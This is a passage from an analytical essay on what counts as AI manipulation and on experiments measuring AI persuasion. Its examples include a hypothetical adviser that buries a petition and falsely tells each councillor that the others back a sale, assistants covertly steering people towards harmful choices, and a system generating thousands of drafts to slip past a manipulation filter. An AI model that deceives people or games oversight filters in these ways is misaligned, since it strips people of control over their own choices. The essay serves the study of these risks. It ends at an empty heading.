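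The link between manipulation and free will is the weakest part of this argument. A reader of the post described manipulation without mentioning free will, as a case where Bob says something that predictably gives Ahmed a false belief, and Ahmed acts on it in a way that serves Bob's preferences. A system that could predict everything Ahmed did could still check whether this had happened. It could also check whether the outcome would have changed if Ahmed's aims had been different, as in the two-way test.

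Byrnes replied that he had discussed free will partly to show that manipulation might have no exact definition. People can be confident that "sock" refers to something real before anyone defines it, but he thinks they should be less confident about "manipulation". His main evidence is that he has reviewed the available definitions and found none that solves his problem. This is a reason for doubt, not proof that no definition exists.

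Byrnes also acknowledges that people can manage well with false mental models. The moon seems to follow people as they walk, and a NASA engineer who sees it that way can still calculate a route there by using a better model and ignoring the false one. He fears that a capable AI would ignore the concept of manipulation in the same way.

His argument is stronger when it relies on the fact that people's goals are unsettled and open to influence. If an AI brainwashed a woman into wanting nothing but paperclips, she might pursue them cleverly and wholeheartedly. She would be acting on her current aims, so anyone who says she has lost control needs some other standard, and researchers have suggested two.

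### What people would have wanted without the AI

The first comes from Harms's rule against moving people's values, which takes an inactive AI as its baseline. Let π be the AI's behaviour, π₀ doing nothing, and V the person's values. Harms uses a measure of similarity, sim, which is 1 if two probability distributions are identical and 0 if they don't overlap. If the AI leaves the person's power unchanged, his score for manipulation is:

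1 ÷ sim(P(V | π), P(V | π₀)) − 1

Suppose that without the adviser, a councillor would have an 80% chance of caring most about income and a 20% chance of caring most about green space. She asks the adviser for a history of the town's common land and gets an honest one, and the chances become 40% and 60%. If sim is the overlap between the two distributions, it is 0.4 + 0.2, or 0.6, and the score is about 0.67. A dishonest history that produced the same shift would get the same score. Harms acknowledged this fault and pointed out that his measure would discourage an AI even from talking about the history of philosophy.

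The baseline can also favour the wrong side. If the adviser did nothing, a property developer might talk the councillor into wanting a car park. Her values "without the AI" would then be the ones the developer had given her. An adviser that helped her resist him would score badly, and to score perfectly, an adviser might have to persuade her to want the car park.

Harms accepted this criticism too. He suggested comparing the councillor with how she would be if the AI froze only for a moment, which would let the adviser protect her from the developer. The honest history would still count against the adviser. Limiting the rule to basic values wouldn't help here either, because the history changed hers. Byrnes has conceded, though, that he may have overstated his objection about plain facts. Harms has since discarded his wider formalism because its measure of power would reward an AI for ruining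 the world, which is a separate problem.

### What people would conclude after ideal reflection

The other standard is what the person would conclude after unlimited time to think in good conditions. Influence counts as manipulation if it leads them away from that conclusion, and as counsel if it leads them towards it. Christiano has discussed judging a message by how far it moves someone away from an idealised process of deliberation. This standard handles the councillor's case better, because she would presumably want to take an honest history into account and ignore a dishonest one.

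But it misclassifies the false blood pressure reading. On reflection, the patient would want to take his tablets, and the lie moves him towards taking them, so it counts as counsel. Engineers could try to fix this by comparing both his beliefs and his decision with the ideal ones. But patients often come away from a doctor's simplified explanation with slightly inaccurate beliefs, so the stricter test might classify that explanation as manipulation too.

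Nobody has defined the ideal process of deliberation either. Byrnes asks whether a person with infinite time would go mad, and how many people would reach true beliefs. Christiano suggests that ideal deliberation may be something people do together, which would make it even harder to say what one person would conclude alone.

A reader of Byrnes's post outlined an idea from the Alignment Research Center that replaces the single ideal thinker with the many people a user might become, depending on what the AI does. The AI acts only if these future selves would approve on the whole. It wouldn't show the user an irresistible advertisement for paperclips, because most of her future selves would never have seen it and would hate a world full of paperclips.

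The answer depends on how much weight each future gets. Suppose one experience would make someone care about cats by one extra point, and no other experience would make them care less. The average shift is half a point if futures with that experience get half the weight, and a tenth of a point if they get a tenth. Somebody has to choose the weights, and that choice partly determines how much the person ought to care about cats.

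### Barnhill's definition

Philosophers have reached a similar position by studying everyday cases. In *You’re Too Smart to Be Manipulated By This Paper*, Barnhill compares two people who use the smell of cookies. A homeowner bakes them to attract buyers for the house, and a baker puts fresh ones in an open window. She thinks the homeowner is manipulating people and the baker isn't. The smell affects people in much the same way in both cases, but it is an acceptable reason to buy a cookie and a poor reason to buy a house.

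Barnhill starts from Noggle's definition, in which a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of ideals for belief, desire or emotion. She tests it on invented stories about President George W. Bush. In one, his political adviser Karl Rove tells him that tough-looking decisions will get him re-elected, and Bush approves torture and the invasion of Iraq. Rove has encouraged excessive self-interest, so this counts as manipulation under Noggle's definition. But Barnhill thinks Rove is advising Bush, not manipulating him.

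She considers adding that manipulation makes people act against their best interests, but this would wrongly exclude a nurse who flirts with a stubborn patient until he takes his heart medicine. She instead defines manipulation as directly influencing people so that they fall short of these ideals in ways that typically aren't in their self-interest, or probably aren't in the circumstances. Her draft also required the influence to be intentional. The definition she published in 2014, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, drops that word, so an auditor could apply it to software without having to establish intent.

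Because the definition says "typically", people can classify the nurse's flirting as manipulation without knowing what is good for this patient. They only need to know that doing things to please a flirt doesn't usually serve people's interests. The Rove story is weaker support for the definition. Rove gave Bush a reason that was relevant to something Bush wanted, so he might also not count as a manipulator under Klenk's definition, which is based on disregard of reasons and doesn't mention self-interest. The cookie example is a better argument, because somebody has to decide what counts as a good reason to buy a house.

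### Living with a vague boundary

Barnhill is also tempted by a suggestion from the philosopher Felicia Ackerman, who listed 16 features of manipulation, including subtlety, ulterior motives and pressure. Ackerman doubted that anyone could say exactly which combinations were enough to make something manipulation. Many words are useful without having exact boundaries, such as "evening" and "night".

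Armstrong agrees that extreme manipulation differs from explanation, even if there is no boundary between them. He supports banning particular practices, especially for a system with limited abilities, because the ban might leave it only methods that are less likely to manipulate. He also thinks that an AI will manipulate people less if its values are close to theirs.

Consent helps distinguish guidance from manipulation in some cases. A reader of Byrnes's post argued that influence people have agreed to is guidance, as in therapy or life coaching. Another replied that a fair number of people agree to coaching or therapy and later feel manipulated. When they agreed, they were predicting that they would welcome the changes, and they might have been wrong.

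People can also judge doubtful cases as they arise. One reader proposed telling an AI not to manipulate its user by the user's own standards, and to report anything borderline. For example, an AI that likes pink ponies might report that it plans to keep describing possible futures in ways that make ponies look wonderful, and the user could tell it to stop. A critic answered that an AI that wanted ponies badly enough might steer the user away from asking, or arrange for somebody else to ask. The user might also come to accept methods he would have called manipulative at the start. Judging case by case therefore works only while the AI can't change the user's standards.

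An advance list of welcome influences fixes those standards, so they don't depend on the gratitude the billionaire might feel after being brainwashed. He could write that his valet may remind him of things his nephews have done and argue with him openly about charities, but may not choose photographs for their emotional effect or bring up the will when he is tired. One reply to *The limits of corrigibility* adds a useful step, in which the AI tells him all the ways it could convince him and asks which he would endorse.

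The list could also limit how much influence the AI has. A reader of Harms's proposal suggested that an AI asked to teach philosophy should influence the student about as much as ordinary philosophy teaching does. It would avoid unusually persuasive lessons but wouldn't try to keep the student from changing her mind.

A list works badly for people who have little idea how they want their values to change. In the charity case, the billionaire might write only "teach me what matters", and the valet would fill in the rest from his own habits. The billionaire also cannot list methods that nobody has thought of. He could require the valet to ask permission before using a new method, but he would need advice from someone other than the valet before granting it.

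### How much each purpose requires

Legislators and developers can ban clear cases of manipulation, such as threats and false medical readings, with very little knowledge of human interests. People with very different aims object to these practices, so banning them doesn't require a theory of what is good for people. Such a ban will sometimes deprive someone of a benefit, like the patient who would have avoided a stroke, but that may be acceptable in exchange for a rule that people can check.

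An auditor needs to know more, because deciding whether the adviser buried the petition requires knowing what the members care about and which facts bear on it. The members can tell her much of this, particularly if they recorded their aims and which influences they welcomed before the adviser arrived. She also needs general knowledge of the kind Barnhill relies on, such as which motives usually lead people to buy the wrong house. She doesn't need to know what the town ought to want. She can report some briefings as doubtful.

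A far more capable optimiser is harder to constrain because it can search for whatever the rules miss. Suppose a filter blocks 99.9% of manipulative briefings. An adviser that writes one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of getting it through, but an adviser that drafts 10,000 and checks them against the filter will find about ten that pass, and can send the most effective. A better filter would help, but Christiano thinks that recognising a manipulative message takes about as much sophistication as composing one. If so, people might need another equally capable AI to build a filter that good.

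Armstrong's argument is most convincing for a system like this. Its designers would need some account of where people should end up, as well as limits on its methods. That account could be incomplete. *The limits of corrigibility* allows that the AI might only have to keep people within a range of acceptable outcomes, where they would still have real choices. But Armstrong thinks even finding that range would take almost all the work of establishing what people value, and avoiding that work was the main attraction of a minimal goal such as "do not disempower people".

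## How far AI systems move beliefs and actions in experiments

How much a ban on manipulation matters in practice depends on how easily an AI system can change what people think and do. Most experiments measure this by asking people to rate their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after they exchange typed messages with an AI that argues for one side. A five-point effect means that the average answer ended up five points higher than it otherwise would have, say 50 instead of 45, not that 5% of people changed sides.

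### Debaters and canvassers

The hardest test so far is *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), which reports four preregistered experiments with 18,978 conversations in all. In the first three, people recruited online discussed one of ten British policy proposals, typically for 14 minutes, without being told whether their partner was a human or an AI. The AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, were instructed to argue with facts and evidence.

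Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with an AI raised agreement by about 13 points. The human persuaders managed less:

| Human persuaders | Average shift in points |
|---|---|
| 132 randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 |
| 87 top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |

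The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues themselves, had three weeks' notice, and were paid for about eight hours of research. The best persuaders could win up to £1,000. The canvassers had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. Even so, no individual debater or member of the public reliably beat the AI's average.

The coaching lasted another eight hours. Debaters practised against the AI, saw which of their own conversations had persuaded people, and could look up what the AI would have written at any point. They used more facts afterwards but gained only about one point, which could easily be chance. The AI they competed with still led by 4.1 points.

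The researchers then limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and length. It normally wrote 294 words in under a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about a minute and a half. With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters. The estimated difference was 0.0 points, with a margin of error of about 1.7 either way.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. Among those who replied, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. Repeated conversations might sustain the effect, but these experiments didn't test that. The human persuaders were also strangers typing messages, so an old friend might persuade a councillor more effectively than a champion debater would.

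Lin and colleagues (2025) tested AI persuasion on voters before national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) reports that the effects were several times larger than those of typical political ads, but finds no evidence of similar persuasion outside experiments.

### Donations and petitions

The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change an answer on a scale without giving anything up. Each participant had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children. The 18 human canvassers came from a firm that had raised money for the charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral chat, a conversation with a canvasser raised the average donation by 6.6 pence, and a conversation with the AI raised it by 21.3 pence. About four and a half months later, the researchers gave participants another £1 and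 detected no effect from either conversation.

*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that AI conversations increased the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. The versions of the AI that changed attitudes most did not reliably produce the most action. People who felt they had learned a lot tended to change their opinions more, but this feeling was not closely linked to what they did.

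This matters for the council because an adviser that needs a councillor's vote might get it without changing the councillor's mind. An auditor who surveyed only the councillors' opinions could miss that influence.

### The quantity of information

The ordinary AI may have been so persuasive because it made more checkable claims. It made about 37 in a conversation, compared with about 12 when slowed to human speed. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in how far people moved. After adjusting for the number of claims, Hackenburg and colleagues found no reliable difference between humans and AI.

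In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. They told the models to use different persuasion strategies, such as telling stories or appealing to people's moral values. Telling the models to provide facts and evidence worked best, with an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling them to be as persuasive as possible.

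Extra training also made models more persuasive. The researchers trained a second model to predict which of at least 12 possible replies would be most persuasive, then used that reply. This raised the effect of a small open model, which people can run on a laptop, from about 6 points to 9. By comparison, they estimated that building a model with ten times as much computing power would add 1.6 points.

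The claims were often wrong. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, only 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. False claims don't seem to be what makes this instruction effective, because another model became no more persuasive when the researchers told it to invent information. In the 2026 experiments, people who heard a larger share of false claims were hardly more likely to think their partner had made things up.

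Under a process definition, this 13-point shift could be rational persuasion, manipulation, or some of each. Someone who hears 37 good reasons and changes her mind has responded to evidence. But if she loses track after the tenth and assumes that a case with so many points must be strong, she has used a shortcut that an adviser could exploit. Hackenburg and colleagues say their data cannot separate these explanations.

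### Personal details and arguing back

The evidence is mixed on whether AI persuades better when it tailors its arguments to each person. In a 2025 debate experiment with GPT-4, according to the magazine Reason, basic personal information made the AI more persuasive but didn't help human debaters. In the much larger experiments on the levers of persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues tried three kinds of tailoring, including training on people's age, politics and earlier answers. These added 0.43 points on average, and no method added more than one point. The town's adviser may therefore not need to know much about each member to persuade them.

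Another possible explanation is that people resist a machine less. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes experiments in which participants discussed questions such as whether to exercise in the morning or the evening. An AI wrote all the replies, but some participants believed they were talking to a person. Those who thought they were talking to an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Many people said an AI had no real opinions or couldn't change its position, which would make arguing with it seem pointless. Tormala and Lu found that people were more open to opposing messages labelled as coming from AI because they thought AI was less biased and less intent on persuading them (Stanford University, 2025).

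If that is right, telling people that they are talking to an AI won't protect them. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026), in *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, tested this with 1,500 British adults and 60 policy issues, chosen because AI had already proved persuasive on them. Support rose by 12.6 points with no label and 13.1 with a prominent AI label. But at least 98% of participants knew they were talking to an AI even without the label, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when people think their partner is human. An earlier study they cite did compare people who believed their partner was human with people who believed it was an AI, and found similar persuasion in both groups. Tomaino's explanation may not hold for every topic.

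A third group saw the AI label together with the chatbot's actual instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its goal. The shift fell to 6.3 points, and people reported arguing back more. The council could likewise require its adviser's instructions to appear at the top of every briefing. This would help only if the instructions shown were real, and the experiment suggests that about half the effect would remain.

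### Promoting and correcting false beliefs

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, tested whether AI is more persuasive when it argues for the truth. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then talked to an AI that argued either for or against it.

A version of GPT-4o with its safety training removed raised people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it. The difference in size between these effects could be due to chance. The ordinary version of GPT-4o raised belief by almost as much, 11.9 points, when it argued for a theory. Large changes were more common when the modified model argued against a theory, with 16% of people moving by at least 40 points, compared with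 7% when it argued in favour.

Corrections worked well. After the first experiment, participants had a second conversation in which they learned that the AI had misled them and saw its false claims rebutted. Their belief fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. But this correction came immediately, from a source that knew exactly what the first AI had claimed, and a councillor who never learns that a briefing misled her would not receive one.

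In another experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its effect when promoting conspiracies fell by about two-thirds, to 4.6 points, while debunking stayed about as effective. Part of the drop came from conversations in which the AI ended up arguing against the theory. Some of the effect remained because the AI could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context, as the adviser did when it buried the petition.

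The developer's choices also mattered. When told to promote a conspiracy theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 mostly ignored the instruction and argued against the theory, so belief fell by 14 points.

### Hidden aims and manipulative tactics

In most of these experiments, the AI argued openly for a position, even if it didn't reveal its instructions. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested covert steering, which is closer to the hidden ruler. It asked 233 people to make imaginary choices about purchases or emotional problems, such as a quarrel with a friend. Each choice had one good option and three harmful ones. Some participants had a neutral assistant, and others had one that secretly scored points for steering them towards a particular harmful option.

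In the emotional cases, people switched to a harmful option 42% of the time with the manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one. In the financial cases, they switched about 60% of the time with the manipulative assistant. The paper reports the neutral rate as 36% in its abstract and 28% in its results, but the gap is large with either figure. Giving the assistant a list of psychological tactics barely changed how often people switched. More than three-quarters of the people with manipulative assistants still described them as helpful.

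These effects are larger than a 13-point shift might suggest, but the choices were easier to influence. The products were fictional and unbranded, and participants spent no money and had little information beyond short descriptions and the assistant. The exact percentages are also uncertain because the 233 participants were divided among six groups.

Google DeepMind's nine studies covered more people and included stakes that looked real. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on public policy, investments and health supplements in Britain, the United States and India. They compared its conversations with a set of one-sided information cards, so they measured the effect of conversation beyond that of one-sided written material. They reported odds, which cannot be converted directly into points on the scale used elsewhere.

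The AI did best on investments. People who talked to it were more likely than people who read the cards to reverse their preferred investment and to stake bonus money on their choice. On public policy, it changed more beliefs and made people more willing to sign a petition. Its results on health were weaker, and in one comparison people who talked to it were less likely than card readers to strengthen their existing view. Results in India differed from those in the other two countries on most measures.

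In one version of these studies, researchers gave the AI a hidden goal and told it to use tactics such as guilt, fear and false urgency. In another, they gave it the same kind of hidden goal but told it not to deceive anyone. On public policy, 30.3% of replies in the first version contained at least one manipulative tactic, compared with 8.8% in the second, yet the two versions changed people's policy views about equally. The first version was more effective on a few measures, such as getting people to reverse their choice of supplement.

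Individual tactics also had inconsistent results. People changed their views less in conversations where the AI appealed to fear or guilt, and more where it disparaged other groups. An AI might turn to guilt when it is already failing to persuade, so this may not mean that guilt backfires. Shen and colleagues used four existing methods for detecting manipulation or persuasion to score conversations in which 1,035 people asked an AI for everyday advice. These scores also did not track how much people's beliefs changed.

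An auditor who counts manipulative phrases in the adviser's briefings can therefore learn whether it treats the members badly. The count doesn't measure how much control the members have lost, because a polite, factual briefing might influence them just as much.

### What a five-point shift does to a vote

The AI's lead over the experts was about five points. A shift of that size could change the result of a yes-or-no vote. Suppose 100 residents hold views spread evenly across the scale, and everyone above 50 votes yes. If everyone moves up five points, the five people who were between 45 and 50 switch to yes, and a tie becomes a 55 to 45 majority.

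The number of votes a five-point shift changes depends on how many people start near the middle. If 80 of the 100 residents have strong views and the other 20 are spread evenly between 20 and 80, fewer than two people change their vote. If 50 residents start between 40 and 60, also spread evenly, 12 or 13 do. A five-point shift can therefore decide a close referendum even though it doesn't change most people's votes.

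People don't all move by the same amount, so counting how many change sides is a better measure. Among people who initially opposed a policy in the debater and canvasser experiments, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human. Some would have changed sides without any persuasion, because people don't always give the same answer when asked twice.

At those rates, an AI adviser would win far more council votes than a human one. Suppose all nine members oppose selling the field, and an AI adviser has a 48% chance of persuading each one independently. It would get the five votes it needs about 45% of the time, compared with about 10% for a human adviser with a 30% chance per member. Over 140 such votes, the AI adviser would win only about 63, so persuasion this strong could not explain the council's record by itself.

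The experiments also come close to the two-way test. Costello and colleagues drew participants from the same pool and varied the AI's aim, and in their first experiment the groups' beliefs ended up about 26 points apart. Across all four experiments, they estimated that this gap was 17.5 points among the quarter of people who were hardest to move and 39.1 points among the quarter who were easiest. That is substantial influence, although everyone had started out unsure. People's starting views also mattered, since just over half of those who opposed a policy did not come to support it after the AI argued for it. Almost all of them would have come to support it if the AI's argument had made their choice inevitable.

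## Whether stronger persuasion could settle people's choices in the real world

Everyone in those experiments had agreed to a conversation, usually for pay. In daily life, people ignore most attempts to persuade them. Whether this protects them depends partly on whether the danger is that an AI could shift average opinion, persuade one chosen person, or settle a choice regardless of what the person thought beforehand. Evidence for one of these is often mistaken for evidence for the others.

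### The problem of getting attention

Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet*, argues that persuading people is the easy part and getting their attention is harder. Tadepalli calls the experiments "easy-mode persuasion" because participants volunteer for long conversations and trust the AI by default. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, divide persuasion into two steps, receiving a message and accepting it:

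P(persuaded) = P(receives) × P(accepts | receives)

Experiments make the first term close to 1, but campaigns can't. In March 2024, Matt Diemer's US election campaign phoned voters with an AI voice called Ashley. According to The Star's *The year of the AI election that wasn’t* (2024), the company behind the calls said fewer than one in ten people answer robocalls of any kind. Most people hung up on Ashley within seconds.

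Text messages do little better. Tadepalli takes the best-known figures from CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). In one campaign, 1.7% of targeted voters replied to the chatbot, and 10% to 20% of those stayed engaged for an hour or more. Marty Santalucia, whose firm sells AI texting, gave a higher reply rate of 5% to 10% in NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?*. He said 10% to 20% of those who reply exchange ten or more texts, which can take less than an hour. He also said 2.5 million texts had produced 20,000 to 30,000 conversations, or about 1%. His figures are consistent if he counts only the longer exchanges as conversations.

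Suppose a campaign texts 100,000 voters and they respond at the rates in the CBS figures. About 1,700 people reply, and 170 to 340 of them stay for a long conversation. If the chatbot wins over one in five of those, the campaign gains 34 to 68 votes.

AI makes persuasion cheaper. Simon reports an estimate by Chen and colleagues of $48 to $75 per persuaded voter, including the cost of reaching people, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But rival campaigns can buy the same chatbots, so some of their effects may cancel out.

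### Why election results are weak evidence

Tadepalli also cites the 2026 US midterms as evidence. The Wesleyan Media Project counted at least $187 million in campaign spending on AI-generated ads. Republicans spent about 90% of it and lost heavily. If the ads had changed minds late in the campaign, Republicans should have beaten their polls, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

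This is weak evidence because nobody knows how the same races would have gone without the ads. If the ads gained Republicans one point while something else gained Democrats five, the polls would still have missed by four. Persuasion early in the campaign would already have shown up in the polls. An AI-generated video is also very different from a conversation. FiftyPlusOne's *AI campaign ads are becoming more common* (2026) points to growing evidence that such ads can backfire.

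The same reasoning can mislead in the other direction. Before Wisconsin's Supreme Court election in April 2026, a group used a chatbot to text more than 1.1 million undecided voters in support of Chris Taylor, who won easily. But Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Voters Chatted with AI Bot Before WI Supreme Court Election* (2026) reports only a little over 10,000 replies. That is too few to explain such a large win, and Taylor's victory doesn't show that the chatbot persuaded any of the voters who replied.

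Foreign propaganda gives Tadepalli another argument. OpenAI's first report on covert influence operations that used its models described five. None scored above 2 on a six-point scale of how far an operation spreads, and some used ChatGPT to write replies to their own posts because nobody else was replying. But OpenAI could report only the operations it had caught, and an operation that people don't notice may be harder to catch.

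### Eight weeks with a slanted chatbot

A field experiment avoids most of these problems. For *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from three US states to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, the researchers secretly instructed the chatbot to argue briefly against the views that 1,422 of these people held on universal basic income (a regular cash payment to everyone) whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. The rest used an ordinary chatbot, and at the end the researchers assigned 632 of them to a single, openly persuasive conversation like those in earlier experiments.

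Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's answers vary. One open conversation moved them by 0.36. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden persuasion would shift the result by about 1 percentage point and the open conversation by about 21. The true effect of the hidden persuasion could be zero, or it could be nearly four points, which could decide a close election.

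Lack of attention explains part of the gap. The chatbot raised basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the people it was supposed to persuade never saw the subject mentioned. This was after the researchers had added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Overall, the hidden instruction increased the share of people who heard at least one argument for the chatbot's side by 51 percentage points. Dividing by that share estimates the effect on people who actually received the message:

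0.034 ÷ 0.51 ≈ 0.07

Even these people moved only about a fifth as far as people in the open conversation. The message was short, typically 54 words about basic income compared with 212 in the open chat. Its effect may also have faded. Among people who had a suitable conversation in the last day before the final survey, the estimated effect of receiving the message was 0.14, although they may have differed from the rest in other ways. Repeating the message didn't seem to help. The third of people whose earlier chats offered the most openings received more than twice as many persuasive messages as the third with the fewest openings, but moved no further.

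A smaller test in the same project is closer to the council's situation. The researchers paid participants to discuss social media with the chatbot, which they had secretly told to present social media favourably to some of them. Opinions shifted by 0.168 standard deviations, and the shift measured three weeks later was 0.101. A hidden slant apparently works better when it concerns the subject the person came to discuss. The council asks its adviser directly about the playing field, so the adviser doesn't have to wait for the subject to come up.

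Some voters now start political conversations with chatbots too. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) describes a woman who couldn't decide whom to vote for in the Los Angeles mayoral race and asked Claude, which recommended the incumbent, Karen Bass. Such requests are still rare. Velez and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that about 0.51% of US conversations with Claude in late September 2026 concerned elections or voting, and about 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation.

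### The Reddit experiment

Researchers from the University of Zurich tested AI persuasion on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. The users didn't know they were in an experiment. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that AI-run accounts posted 1,783 comments over roughly four months. The researchers counted "deltas", which the original poster gives to comments that change or significantly challenge their view.

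*Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings* (Linch, 2026), an article for the research organisation Forethought, puts the accounts at the 98th percentile of real users. Contractors in an OpenAI test had rated written arguments by the same model, GPT-4o, at about the 78th percentile.

The accounts posed as a sexual assault survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The forum's users had not consented, and its rules banned bots and undisclosed AI. Its moderators called the experiment "psychological manipulation", as The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent* reports, while the researchers said that they had ethics approval and that the benefits outweighed the risks. The university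 stood by its approval but warned the lead researcher, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). The researchers then decided not to publish. The moderators also disputed that the deception was necessary, arguing that OpenAI had used the forum's data without experimenting on people who hadn't agreed, according to Engadget's *Researchers secretly experimented on Reddit users with AI-generated comments* (2025).

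Linch thinks the lies make the experiment more realistic, since anyone using AI to seize power would lie too. That is a fair point, but it's easy to conclude too much from the result. People on this forum had asked others to challenge them, so the accounts didn't have to win their attention. A comment can also earn a delta without reversing anyone's opinion. And the 98th percentile only ranks the accounts against other users. If most users rarely earn deltas, an account could rank that high even if most of its comments changed nobody's mind.

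### The case for concern

Linch largely agrees with the sceptics about current AI. Linch's October article ranked it between an ordinary person and an ordinary professional at persuasion, defined broadly to include building relationships and leading movements. Linch gave more weight to the lack of visible real-world effects than to the experiments. Linch also sees no sign that industries built on persuasion have adopted AI as eagerly as software engineers have.

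In *Why I worry about superhuman AI persuasion* (2026), Linch expects that AI could soon become meaningfully better than the best people at several kinds of persuasion. An AI that was a much better politician than Bill Clinton would qualify, even if it couldn't hypnotise anyone. Linch has since become somewhat less confident that this will happen before AI can fully automate AI research.

Experiments also leave out several kinds of influence that concern Linch. One is changing what people expect others to do, as when each general supports a coup because he thinks all the others will. Suppose all nine council members oppose selling the field, but none wants to cast the only vote against it. The adviser privately tells each member that the other eight have decided to sell, and all nine vote for the sale. Their opinions about selling haven't changed, so a survey like those in the experiments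 would show no effect. The deception would fail if two members told each other what the adviser had said.

Long relationships could also matter. *Risks from AI persuasion* argues that people rarely change what they do about important matters after brief contact with someone they don't trust, but may do so after long personal contact. The basic income experiment tested part of this, since people used the chatbot for twelve weeks. But the chatbot's arguments were brief and rare, unlike those of a close friend who keeps returning to a subject.

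An AI that supplies most of someone's information can also back up its own claims. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical lie supported by six sources, all of which trace back to the AI that told it. The listener has no particular reason to doubt the lie, because the AI has said many surprising things that turned out to be true.

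A reader replying to *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* asked what catastrophic thing an AI could convince people of that human advisers couldn't. The reader was more worried about whether people could trust AI advisers once events moved too fast for humans to follow, and thought "persuasion" was a misleading name for that problem. The distinction makes little practical difference for the council, because the adviser doesn't need to be a brilliant persuader if the members accept whatever it recommends.

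### What the evidence supports

| Claim | Evidence so far | What nobody has tested well |
|---|---|---|
| AI can move average opinion | Strong for open conversations, weak for hidden persuasion in ordinary use | Sustained, forceful persuasion in ordinary use |
| AI can move a chosen person | Many people change sides after one conversation | Choosing someone in advance and trying for months |
| AI can settle a choice whatever the person's starting point | None from conversation alone | An adviser that also controls information and options |

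We can learn little about any one person from an average effect. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that 13 people in 100 went from total opposition to total support and nobody else moved. A second conversation with an AI would probably win over a smaller share of opponents than the first, because the people who held out are likely to be harder to persuade. If it did win over 48% of the remaining opponents, as the first did in the contests with human experts, the total would reach 73%.

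To settle a choice, an AI would have to persuade almost everyone, whichever side they started on, and one conversation clearly doesn't do that.

### Possible limits

Persuasion may have a natural limit. If AI beats experts mainly by supplying more information, as Hackenburg and colleagues suggest, a system that wrote ten times as much might be only slightly more persuasive, because people can read only so fast. A commenter on *Slightly super persuasion will do* suggested that humans may already be close to the limit in persuasion, though not in mathematics, because persuading others has probably helped people have children for a very long time. The commenter was unsure, because language models already seemed fairly persuasive.

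*When and Why is Persuasion Hard?* (2024) gives a reason to think persuasion has more room to improve. It proves that finding a persuasive message is NP-hard, meaning no known method does it quickly in every case, while adopting a message that someone else supplies is easy. Many effective arguments may therefore still be undiscovered, and a system that can search far more possibilities might find them. But the proof applies to machines too, and it doesn't show how much better their arguments would be.

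People also resist more when they care about the subject. Velez and colleagues chose basic income partly because few Americans have firm views on it, and they expect smaller effects on polarised issues. Linch makes a similar criticism of the donation experiment, in which people gave away fractions of a pound. This resistance would give the council only limited protection, because its members probably felt strongly about few of the 140 recommendations.

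Other AI systems could help people resist, as in the conspiracy experiments, where the correcting AI had information on which claims to rebut. Velez and colleagues suggest that auditors could regularly ask a chatbot the same questions and watch for more politicised answers. This should catch a slant aimed at millions of users, but it could easily miss one that appeared only when a particular minister was asking. A second adviser would also be little use if it took its facts from the first.

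The sceptics' evidence is least reassuring when only a few people make the decision. A campaign has to reach thousands of strangers, but the adviser needs five votes from nine councillors whose job includes reading its briefings. Powerful people have some protection that ordinary voters lack, such as staff who disagree with each other and opponents looking for mistakes, but part-time councillors with one source of advice have very little of it.

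### Observations that would settle the dispute

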